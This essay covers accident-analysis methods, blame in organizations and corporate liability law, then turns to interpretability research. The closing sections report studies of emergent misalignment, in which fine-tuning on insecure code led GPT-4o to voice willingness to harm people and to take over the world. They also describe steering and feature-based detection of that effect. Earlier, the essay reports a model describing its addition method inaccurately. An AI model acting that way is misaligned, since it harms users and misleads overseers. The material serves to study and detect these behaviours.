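This can happen without a part failing or anyone breaking a rule. The U.S. Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that the FAA consider adding "feedback paths" to the process so that it learns of every design change, a remedy that follows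 from the diagram.

The loop shows that an unsafe approval could happen without anyone breaking a rule, but it doesn't rule out that someone did. The House Transportation Committee titled one section of its report "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". An analyst would write "inadequate feedback" on the diagram whether an engineer had forgotten to update a document or had kept it vague on purpose. In CAST, the analyst also asks why the feedback was inadequate, but has to get the answer from emails and witnesses.

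The same kind of mismatch existed further down, between Boeing and the pilots. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, applied CAST to both 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had documented its assumption that pilots would recognize continuous nose-down stabilizer movement as a "runaway" and follow the checklist for it. This depended on another assumption nobody had written down, that a false activation of MCAS would look like continuous movement.

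MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts with pauses between them, but the checklist described a runaway as continuous movement. Rose concludes that aviation's safety standards lack a systematic way to find assumptions that engineers do not realize they are making.

### How much do analysts agree?

A method for explaining accidents should give similar results when different people use it on the same accident. Early comparisons could not test this well. In *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012), Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter had a different analyst apply each of three methods, AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS, to the drowning of six students and their teacher in a New Zealand gorge. HFACS is a list of failure types based on the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. The three analyses differed considerably, and the researchers recommended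 adding a list of failure types to AcciMap. However, some of the differences may have come from the analysts rather than the methods.

Underwood and Waterson had a similar problem when they analyzed the Grayrigg train derailment. Underwood applied STAMP and an Australian version of the Swiss cheese model, Waterson applied AcciMap, and they discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. They found that all three methods could cover the whole system and that the much-criticized Swiss cheese model was still usable. STAMP gave the fullest account of how the parts of the system interacted, but it took about twice as long as the others and did not show the accident clearly in one diagram. They rated AcciMap's reliability low and that of the other two moderate, but acknowledged that these ratings were subjective.

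In *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018) compared four existing studies of the South Korean ferry Sewol, which sank in 2014, killing more than 300 people, to measure how far the analyses agreed. Two of the studies used AcciMap and two used STAMP. The causes identified in the two STAMP studies overlapped by 65 percent, and those in the two AcciMap studies by 38 percent. The overlap between studies using different methods was as low as 8 percent.

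Each of the first two figures depends on a single pair of studies, so one unusual analyst could have changed it greatly. The 8 percent may also exaggerate the disagreement, because an AcciMap lists events and decisions while STAMP lists failures of control, and two analysts may describe the same problem in ways that are hard to match. Still, a reader who saw only one of the four studies would not have known how much the others differed from it.

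The most careful test is *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023). Thirty people, most of them with a postgraduate degree, analysed the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They learned AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, worked alone for an hour with each, and repeated the whole exercise four weeks later. The researchers compared each person's two attempts, and also compared ten of the more experienced participants with one another.

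Simple percentages can be misleading here, because analysts agree about most of the links they leave out. Suppose there are 100 possible links between causes, and two analysts draw 20 each, with 8 in common. They agree about 76 of the 100, namely the 8 they both drew and the 68 that neither drew, although each left out most of the other's links. The study therefore used a correlation coefficient:

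(both × neither − first only × second only) ÷ √(first's total × second's total × first's omissions × second's omissions)

For this example, the score is (8 × 68 − 12 × 12) ÷ √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80), or 0.25. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship between the two analyses. The researchers counted 0.8 as strong.

| Typical agreement | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
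| Same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Different people | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Analysts agreed more about which level a cause belonged to than about what it influenced. With AcciMap, one analyst typically matched 57 percent of another's choices of level but only 27 percent of the other's links. Even when analysts repeated their own analysis, they matched an average of 36 percent of their earlier links. This is a serious weakness because the links turn a list of problems into an explanation.

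These results probably make the methods look better than they are, because the researchers gave everyone a list of causes and, for CAST, a finished diagram of the controllers. They accept that agreement would have been lower if participants had made their own diagrams. CAST may have done better than AcciMap partly because its task was easier. Its users classified 17 causes, while AcciMap users classified 37 and also had to draw links between them. On the other hand, longer training might improve the results, since only two of the thirty participants had reported at least medium expertise in CAST beforehand.

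Other studies also found limited agreement. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) found that newly trained practitioners' analyses correlated only weakly to moderately with experts' analyses. In a 2022 healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long, three teams drew AcciMaps of the same case with 15, 21 and 31 links. The teams agreed more about the people and processes closest to the accident than about the organization above them.

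Software might make analyses more consistent, but the evidence so far is limited. In *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) asked ChatGPT 3.5 to analyse a British Airways flight that lost a cockpit windscreen in 1990. The model left out air traffic control, then placed it under the flight crew's command, and got a part number wrong. Because the model was already old and the researchers studied only one accident, which had a published explanation, the result is weak evidence of what current AI models can do.

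### Objections and replies

Analysts know the outcome, and this affects which facts look important. They don't draw AcciMaps of trains that arrived safely, even if someone had also forgotten an inspection. Defenders of CAST reply that it guards against hindsight by having analysts ask why each decision seemed right to the person at the time. Leveson also wants analysts to keep facts separate from interpretation and to include the views of operators, managers, engineers and regulators. This should help, but analysts still have to imagine not knowing the outcome.

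A method also cannot supply evidence that the investigators did not collect. Underwood and Waterson worked from the official Grayrigg report, which did not always specify which parts of Network Rail's management had contributed to the accident, so they had to combine several parts into one box. They also could not tell whether years of reorganization had moved the railway closer to danger, a question an analyst using Rasmussen's theory would ask. A diagram may make such gaps visible, but this helps only while someone can still investigate them. At GM, an investigator who drew the controllers would have had to ask who was supposed to tell the airbag team when an engineer changed the switch.

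The causal links are harder to defend. Nobody can test whether the FAA's engineers would have demanded a second sensor in 2016 if they had been given accurate papers. Nor can anyone test Leveson's claim that something else would have set off an accident at Bhopal. Investigators can test some links, for instance by putting airline crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading and all the alarms it causes. For links between offices, the best available substitute for an experiment is usually to compare many similar organizations, which requires more than an analysis of one accident.

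A further objection to STAMP is that "inadequate control" describes every accident once it has happened, so the phrase alone explains very little. An analysis becomes informative when it names a particular controller and the feedback that controller lacked, because other people can then check whether the feedback was missing.

Many defenders of accident-analysis methods care more about preventing the next accident than about finding the one correct explanation of the last. They consider two analysts who identify different weaknesses to have both done something useful. Filho and colleagues found that the STAMP studies of the Sewol produced a wider range of recommendations than the AcciMap studies. But in an earlier version of the comparison, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) found that the recommendations reflected what each analyst knew and focused on. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis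 methods* adds that combining unreliable analyses collects false causes as well as real ones.

Researchers have tried to reduce the analyst's freedom by supplying standard lists of contributing factors. Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) tested one for outdoor activities that contains 107 specific factors. Such lists should make answers more uniform, but analysts can agree on a wrong answer if the list leaves out the right one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly warns that a STAMP analysis holds only within the frame the analyst chose, and that more detail may make it easier to mistake a system that passes the analysis for a safe one.

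### What kind of explanation do the methods provide?

Accident-analysis methods are worst at prediction. Rasmussen's theory implies that an organization under steady pressure to save money will become less safe, but it doesn't predict when an accident will happen or what kind it will be. Rose's thesis also applied STPA, a companion to CAST for finding hazards in advance, to the systems involved in the 737 MAX crashes. STPA helped identify unstated assumptions about pilots, but Rose already knew how the aircraft had crashed. A convincing test would be to publish such an analysis of a new aircraft and see how many of the aircraft's later problems it had identified.

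The methods are more useful for identifying changes that would have altered the outcome. Claims about such changes can be strong when the changes are close to the physical accident. For example, an inspection of the points at Grayrigg should have revealed their condition, and comparing two sensors could have stopped MCAS from acting on one false reading. The arrows at higher levels of the diagram are better understood as hypotheses, and analysts in the healthcare study also agreed least at those levels.

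CAST gives more weight to people's reasons than a chain of errors does, because analysts using it examine what each person believed. But Underwood and Waterson sometimes found it hard to separate the reason for a decision from the circumstances in which someone made it. The person also may not have held the belief that makes the decision look sensible. Michael Teal's approval of the more powerful MCAS makes sense if, as he told House investigators, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor. An analyst can include that explanation in the diagram, but the main evidence for it is Teal's own account.

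## Is "nobody decided" an explanation or an excuse?

Accident analysts often try to show why each person's conduct seemed sensible at the time. If they succeed for everyone involved, it is tempting to conclude that nobody is to blame. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody in the organization intended the harm.
2. Nobody in it knew enough to foresee the harm.
3. People are to blame for a harm only if they intended it or knew enough to foresee it.
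4. Therefore, nobody is to blame.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to either say which premise is false or argue that "nobody" excludes the organization itself.

### Intention, foresight and negligence

Often nobody intended the final harm. There is no sign that anyone at NASA, GM or Boeing wanted people to die. But people can still be to blame for what they did intend. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS differently to outsiders because they wanted to avoid extra certification work. They are answerable for that plan whether or not they expected a crash.

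Whether anyone could foresee the harm depends on how precisely we describe it. No GM engineer could have known which drivers would die, but one manager warned that the Cobalt's stalls could be unsafe. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues that a general expectation is enough. An executive who gives crews strong incentives to finish quickly should expect some of them to compromise on safety, even if she can't say which crew or how. Before spring 2012, most people at GM could plausibly claim that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, but for several of them this was no longer true afterwards.

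The premise about blame is the hardest to accept. We blame a pharmacist who hands out the wrong drug because she did not read the label, even though she neither intended nor foresaw the harm. People in an organization can be similarly negligent if they fail to ask a question that their job gave them reason to ask, or if they create or keep a structure in which the answer would never reach them. Whoever let a single GM engineer approve parts that missed their specifications might be at fault even if they had never heard of the ignition switch.

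The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen defend a stricter view, that ignorance can be culpable only if it results from an earlier act the person knew was wrong. If the pharmacist forgot to check, there may be no such act. George Sher replies that people can be responsible for lapses they were unaware of when the lapses come from their own attitudes and habits.

The strict view is somewhat easier to satisfy in organizations, because people knowingly accept duties when they take a job. A manager hired to investigate defects probably knows he is neglecting something when he puts off an inquiry. People have a much stronger defense under the strict view when nobody had given them the duty, as with the total increase in accepted O-ring damage at NASA.

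### The problem of many hands

Thompson gave the difficulty its usual name in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. He thought the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether they acted under compulsion or in excusable ignorance.

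One common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Suppose three managers all vote to keep selling a dangerous product, when two votes would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that the product would have stayed on sale without her vote. If that excuses one of them, it excuses all three, and then nobody caused what they all voted for. Thompson uses a test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, which counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary when no other act was sufficient for the result. If any one of the managers had voted no, the other two votes would both have been necessary, so all three managers helped cause the outcome.

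Thompson thinks that investigators could pursue individuals much further than they usually do. He criticizes the 9/11 Commission for declining to blame anyone. One of its chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Its report contained sentences such as "Information was not shared," which don't identify who failed to share it. On this view, refusing to name decision-makers can weaken an explanation as well as excuse people, because anyone redesigning an office needs to know what its occupant decided and what else that person could realistically have done.

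He also admits that even after investigators have assigned all the blame they fairly can to individuals, the harm may be far greater than the sum of the individual faults. They can then ask who designed the organization, but many people will have contributed to that too, some of them long gone. Thompson proposes putting named people in charge of watching an organization's structure from now on, so that it will be clear whom to blame if they neglect it. As he notes, this involves even more people. It also requires overseers who know the organization well but do not depend on it, and such people are hard to find.

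### Can the organization itself be to blame?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue instead, in *Group Agency* (2011), that an organization is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand what is at stake and has control over which option it takes. Their theorem about majority voting suggests why an organization's responsibility might not reduce to that of its members, since a committee with a fixed procedure can reach a position that none of its members holds. Pettit also argued that if we blame only individuals, people will have an incentive to organize themselves so that nobody is at fault.

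Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, describe Pettit's conclusion as a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible but none of its members are. They think Pettit and Thompson are too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility. In the voting cases, for example, the members could often have foreseen what their procedure might produce, and they agreed to use it.

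Thompson objects to holding *only* the group responsible, because its members are then either all equally to blame or all excused. He also doubts that it matters much in practice whether an organization is a moral agent, since courts can fine it and individuals will bear the cost either way. At GM, the cost fell on shareholders who had never heard of the switch.

List and Pettit's conditions do not fit some of the cases well. GM's recall process could weigh evidence and order a recall, so the company seems to have had the understanding and control they require. NASA, however, never formed a judgement about the total risk it had accepted. A defender of group responsibility could say that NASA could and should have formed one, which would amount to accusing the organization itself of negligence.

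### Accountability sinks

Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) how organizations can leave the people they harm with nobody to complain to. An *accountability sink* is a structure that breaks the link between a decision and anyone who could answer for it. Typically, a rule determines the decision, the employee who applies the rule cannot change it, and whoever wrote the rule never hears about the result.

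One of his examples is from 1999, when KLM staff at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam put 440 live squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The airline said it had acted correctly in formal terms but had made an ethical mistake. Presumably nobody writing a rule about animals without papers had pictured this.

A structure like this can spare its managers unpleasant conversations, but they also stop learning from the people affected. Some of these structures are useful, though. A school that allocates places by lottery protects its head teacher from pleading parents and stops well-connected families from using their influence to get places ahead of poorer ones.

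### Does diffusion suit the powerful?

Accountability sinks can develop without anyone planning them. A more suspicious view is that companies scatter knowledge because it benefits them. In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three common pictures of a company that breaks the law: an *amoral calculator* that weighs profit against punishment, a citizen that disagrees with the rule on principle, and an incompetent organization that fails to control its staff. Vaughan began her Challenger research with a picture something like the amoral calculator, but abandoned it.

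A company that decides by comparing costs can benefit from diffuse responsibility. Suppose a repair costs $100 million, and skipping it carries a 10 percent chance of an $800 million penalty. The expected penalty is $80 million, so skipping the repair is cheaper. If clear records would raise the chance of punishment to 20 percent, the expected penalty becomes $160 million, and the repair is cheaper. The company therefore saves money by keeping its records vague. Its executives may gain even more, since they keep their bonuses while shareholders pay the fine.

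If diffusion is unintended, an organization should lose useful information, such as news of wasted money or a missed sale, about as often as it loses incriminating information, such as news of a hazard. If diffusion is deliberate, profitable information should get through while information about legal liability stops just below the people it would embarrass. People should also put less in writing after a lawsuit, and communication should improve when the penalty for ignorance rises. Evidence that a manager had refused a proposal to close a gap between departments, and had benefited from that gap, would be especially revealing.

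By these tests, calculation explains little about the early years at GM. Rejecting the cheap new key in 2005 was a very bad decision for any company that understood the risk of deaths and lawsuits. Calculation better explains the bulletin that left out the word "stall" and the "offline" discussions after 2012. NASA's files are full of signed analyses of O-ring damage, which a calculating organization would not want to leave behind.

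A structure can also begin innocently and survive because it is convenient. A manager may notice that bad news never reaches her and leave things that way. "Nobody decided" can truthfully explain how the gap arose, but it would be an excuse for why the gap remains, because she decided to keep it.

### Adding up what employees know

Lawyers face the same problem when a crime requires knowledge or intent and no single person at a company seems to have had it. American federal courts treat an employee's knowledge as the company's if the employee gained it on the job. It is less clear whether they may also combine what several employees knew.

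*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the best-known case in which a court held that a company can know something no single employee knows. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than that amount. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but this bank did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit agreed, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among employees and should not escape liability just because nobody had combined it.

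The judge treated intent differently, telling jurors that to convict, they also had to find that an employee had willfully failed to report or that the bank had been "flagrantly indifferent" to its duties. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because the man was "a good customer". The jury acquitted that head teller and a colleague but convicted the bank. Given the former teller's testimony, the prosecution may not have needed to combine what different employees knew.

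The D.C. Circuit (2010) rejected the same approach in a civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), in which the trial judge had told jurors to treat everything the company's employees knew as one pool of information. SAIC had promised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advice free of conflicts of interest on recycling radioactive materials, while also working for businesses involved in such recycling. The jury found that SAIC had knowingly made false claims for payment, and the company faced about $6.5 million in tripled damages and penalties.

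The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict because this instruction could turn an honest failure of communication into fraud. Jurors could have found against SAIC even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court let the breach of contract verdict stand.

But the court still allowed the government to argue that a contractor was reckless or deliberately ignorant if its structure kept it from learning that its claims were false. The court distinguished the Bank of New England case partly on the ground that intent there had depended on specific employees. That description is not quite right, since the jury could also have relied on the bank's flagrant indifference.

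The two approaches would give different answers about GM in 2007, when separate groups of employees knew about the loose switch and the failing airbags. A court that added these facts together would find that GM knew about the danger five years before any group of its engineers worked it out. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, prosecutors would need one person who knew both facts or evidence that GM had been reckless in keeping them apart. Under either approach, prosecutors would have to prove a state of mind, but not explain why the company behaved as it did. Showing that the company was very badly managed could be part of that proof.

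### From the *Herald* to the law of 2026

On March 6, 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had asked the company for warning lights on the bridge, but managers dismissed the idea. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company.

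Prosecutors charged the ferry's operator and seven individuals with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit the crime, but English law at the time required proof that someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. Prosecutors could not add together the faults of several managers. In 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, and prosecutors dropped the case against the other two. The inquiry had explained the disaster well, but the case failed because prosecutors could not prove the whole offence against any one senior person.

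Green's *The story of corporate manslaughter* traces the later legal reform to the *Herald* and other British disasters of the 1980s. Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an organization is guilty if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and falls "far below what can reasonably be expected". Senior management's part must be a substantial element of the failure. According to the official notes to the Act, liability no longer depends on the guilt of any individual. The solicitor Guy Bastable, quoted in *Extract from an article on corporate manslaughter act 2007*, says prosecutors can combine the failings of several senior managers.

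When an organization has broken health and safety law, jurors may also consider whether its "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" encouraged the breach or led people to tolerate it. Evidence of what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance could therefore count against a company. Prosecutors have to show that bad management caused the death, but they don't have to discover anyone's reasons. The only punishment is a fine, though a court can also order the organization to correct what went wrong.

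These cases are still slow, even though they no longer require a guilty individual. Part of Didcot power station in Oxfordshire collapsed during demolition in February 2016, killing four workers. Inquisitr's *Didcot Power Station collapse* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged two companies and five men only on December 1, 2026. Prosecutors are still considering charges over the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports that lawyers expect difficulty because there are many possible defendants and the chains of responsibility are complex.

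Parliament has since made it easier to convict companies of other crimes. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since June 29, 2026, makes an organization guilty of any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that "senior manager" can include people well below the board, such as regional managers and heads of divisions. The company can be guilty even if it had excellent procedures for preventing the crime.

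Section 250 would not help prosecutors when knowledge is spread across several people, because they still have to prove that one senior manager committed the whole offence. Bad management is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. The rule may give a company a reason to keep senior managers uninformed, at least for crimes that require knowledge. A version limited to economic crimes had been in force since December 2023, but Slaughter and May reported in May 2026 that prosecutors had not brought a case under it.

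## How is behaviour spread across a neural network, and how much of it can be explained?

A court can question each employee about their part in a decision, even when none of them knew the whole story. Researchers can't question the parts of a neural network, but they can read its internal numbers, run it again from the same starting state (a *replay*), and change one part to see what else changes (an *intervention*). *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that uses these methods to work out how a network's internal numbers produce its behaviour.

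### Why one neuron seldom has one meaning

A network's basic units are called *neurons*. Knowing what each neuron responds to usually isn't enough to explain a language model because, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, most neurons do several jobs that seem unrelated. A single weight is even less informative, because weights act together.

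The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature is a particular combination of activations across many neurons, called a direction, and the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, where training arranged the features into triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

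The triangle is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a network has two neurons but has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network measures how much of a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the feature's number for that neuron in the table, then adding the two products. If only A is present, the activations are 1 and 0. The result is 1 for A but −0.5 for B and C, because each pair of directions overlaps by −0.5. The network then replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

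If A and B are both present, their activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The network gets 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, so it detects the right features at half their strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and the network detects nothing.

Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is independently present in 5 percent of inputs, two or more coincide in about 0.7 percent of inputs. If each is present in 50 percent, two or more coincide in half of inputs. Most topics are absent from most texts, so a language model can store a great many features this way with few errors.

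The drawback is that single neurons become hard to interpret. If the first neuron's activation is 0.5, A may be present at half strength, or together with either B or C. Reading the second neuron as well distinguishes these cases, but it is just as ambiguous on its own.

*Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Researchers are still working out when features begin to overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate stage in which a small network drops some features while the rest already overlap.

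### Looking for features

Researchers usually don't know in advance which directions a network uses. To find them, they most often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a long list of directions, called a *dictionary*, and approximates each set of activations using only a few of them. In the triangle example, a good dictionary would have three entries and describe the activations 0.5 and 0.87 as "A and B".

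A person or another language model then reads the texts in which an entry is most active and labels it, for example as "sarcasm". The label is only a hypothesis. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, rates a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples. A better test is whether the label predicts when the entry will be active in new texts, including texts that nearly fit the label.

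### How a model added 36 and 59

Because a list of features does not explain how a network gets from a question to an answer, researchers look for *circuits*, groups of connected features that do a job together. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025) and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models.

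The team trained a "replacement model" in which 30 million features replace many of the original neurons. Then, for each prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones. An arrow's size is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the strength of the connection, so an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6.

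A full attribution graph can have millions of arrows. A program removes the least important parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Researchers then group similar features by hand, a slow step that *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has partly automated.

When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed several paths operating at once. One path dealt only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimated the size of the answer, and one arrived at a sum near 92. Neither result is enough alone, but together they point to 95.

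The researchers tested this by reversing the activations of the features for a final 6. The last-digit path largely shut down, while the size estimate hardly changed. The model then answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, it answered 91. Using the remaining digit twice would explain the 98 but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The intervention is good evidence that the paths are separate, but it doesn't fully explain what happens when one of them fails.

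The feature for 6 and 9 also turned up in texts without sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959. The model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Studying this feature only in arithmetic problems would have missed part of what it does.

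The team also asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, the method taught in school. But the graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. People also often give a plausible reason instead of the real one.

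### Taking the parameters apart

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the network, so it is hard to relate the graph to the network's own parameters. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to split up those parameters themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presented an early version, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model with 67 million parameters.

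A neural network stores its weights in large tables. Bushnaq and colleagues write each table as a sum of much simpler tables, called subcomponents, each of which detects one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. A training procedure searches for subcomponents that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any given input. The rest must be removable in any combination, including combinations that a program picks to disrupt the network's output as much as possible. Without this requirement, the procedure could produce narrow subcomponents that fit the data but play no role in the real network.

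They found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205, or about 2 percent, at each position in a text. Many had a recognizable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to forms of the verb "to be". Most of those they examined in the model's *attention heads*, the units that move information between words, were spread across several heads. A researcher who studied one head at a time would have seen only fragments of them.

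To measure how much of the model's ability this description captures, the researchers find the point in the original model's training when it performed equally well. With every subcomponent switched on, that point is 82 percent of the way through training. It falls to between 8 and 12 percent with only the important ones on, and to 27 percent if the unimportant ones are randomly weakened rather than all removed. An earlier dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 scored 10 percent, although it replaced just one layer of that model.

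These percentages make the loss look larger than it is, because a model improves fastest at the start of its training. The small model's average prediction error rose only from 2.71 to about 3. But a model picks up its subtler abilities late in training, and an investigator may most want to explain those. The subcomponents also failed the toughest version of the removal test, in which the program had 160 steps to search for a damaging combination. They held up moderately well when it had 20.

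### What an intervention can prove

An intervention is more convincing if it produces a specific change that the researchers predicted. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for Texas with features for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Random damage would have been unlikely to produce California's capital.

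Even when an intervention changes a network's answer as expected, it may not show how the network normally produces that answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Aleksandar Makelov and others in which this happened. The altered direction combined a part that varied with the concept but had no effect on the output and a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. Changing them together sent a signal along a route that the network did not otherwise use.

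Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. If two paths can each produce an answer, removing either one may change nothing, just as changing one of the three managers' votes may not change the outcome. Researchers can guard against both mistakes by making the same change to randomly chosen features, checking for side effects and testing other possible paths.

### Harm that no training example asks for

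*Emergent misalignment* is the closest parallel to harm that an organization causes without any written order. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world.

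It did this in about 20 percent of its answers to eight questions the researchers had selected for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the rate as 6 percent on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate of how common such answers were.

The control experiments make the result harder to dismiss. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that was clearly for teaching. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and it mattered whether the person asking had a legitimate reason to want it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that a model showing the effect can still refuse openly harmful requests, unlike one whose safeguards a user has bypassed.

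An auditor who read all 6,000 examples would find a lot of bad code, but no instructions to threaten people or seek power. The parallel with organizations is imperfect. The researchers chose the flawed code deliberately, and a competent programmer could have spotted the flaws, whereas engineers at NASA believed that each step was safe.

The effect is also less general than it seemed in the first reports. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. It tended to appear late in training, after a model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned.

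*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the results depend on superficial properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the cure depended largely on the length of the responses. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates of it could misbehave in very different ways.

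### Tracing the effect to a few directions

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They compared how active its features were before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. From a dictionary of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested them by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Too much steering produces nonsense, so they limited it to keep incoherent answers to at most 10 percent.

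Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful, named the "toxic persona", is most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened its imitation of nasty characters, because such characters would give bad answers, and the model took on the rest of their behaviour too.

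The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the model still passed every behavioural test. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the malicious answers.

Later researchers tested how far such directions control other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered individual features in four open models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, replaced the output of five attention heads in a small model that had become misaligned with that of the original version. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a larger misaligned model towards honesty.

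| Source | Model and change | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetter and colleagues | Well-behaved Gemma 3 27B, one feature added | About 0% | 62% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Misaligned Gemma 2 9B, one feature subtracted | 17–28% | About 1% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B trained on risky financial advice, five heads replaced | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B trained on harmful medical advice, five heads replaced | 38.9% | 22.9% |
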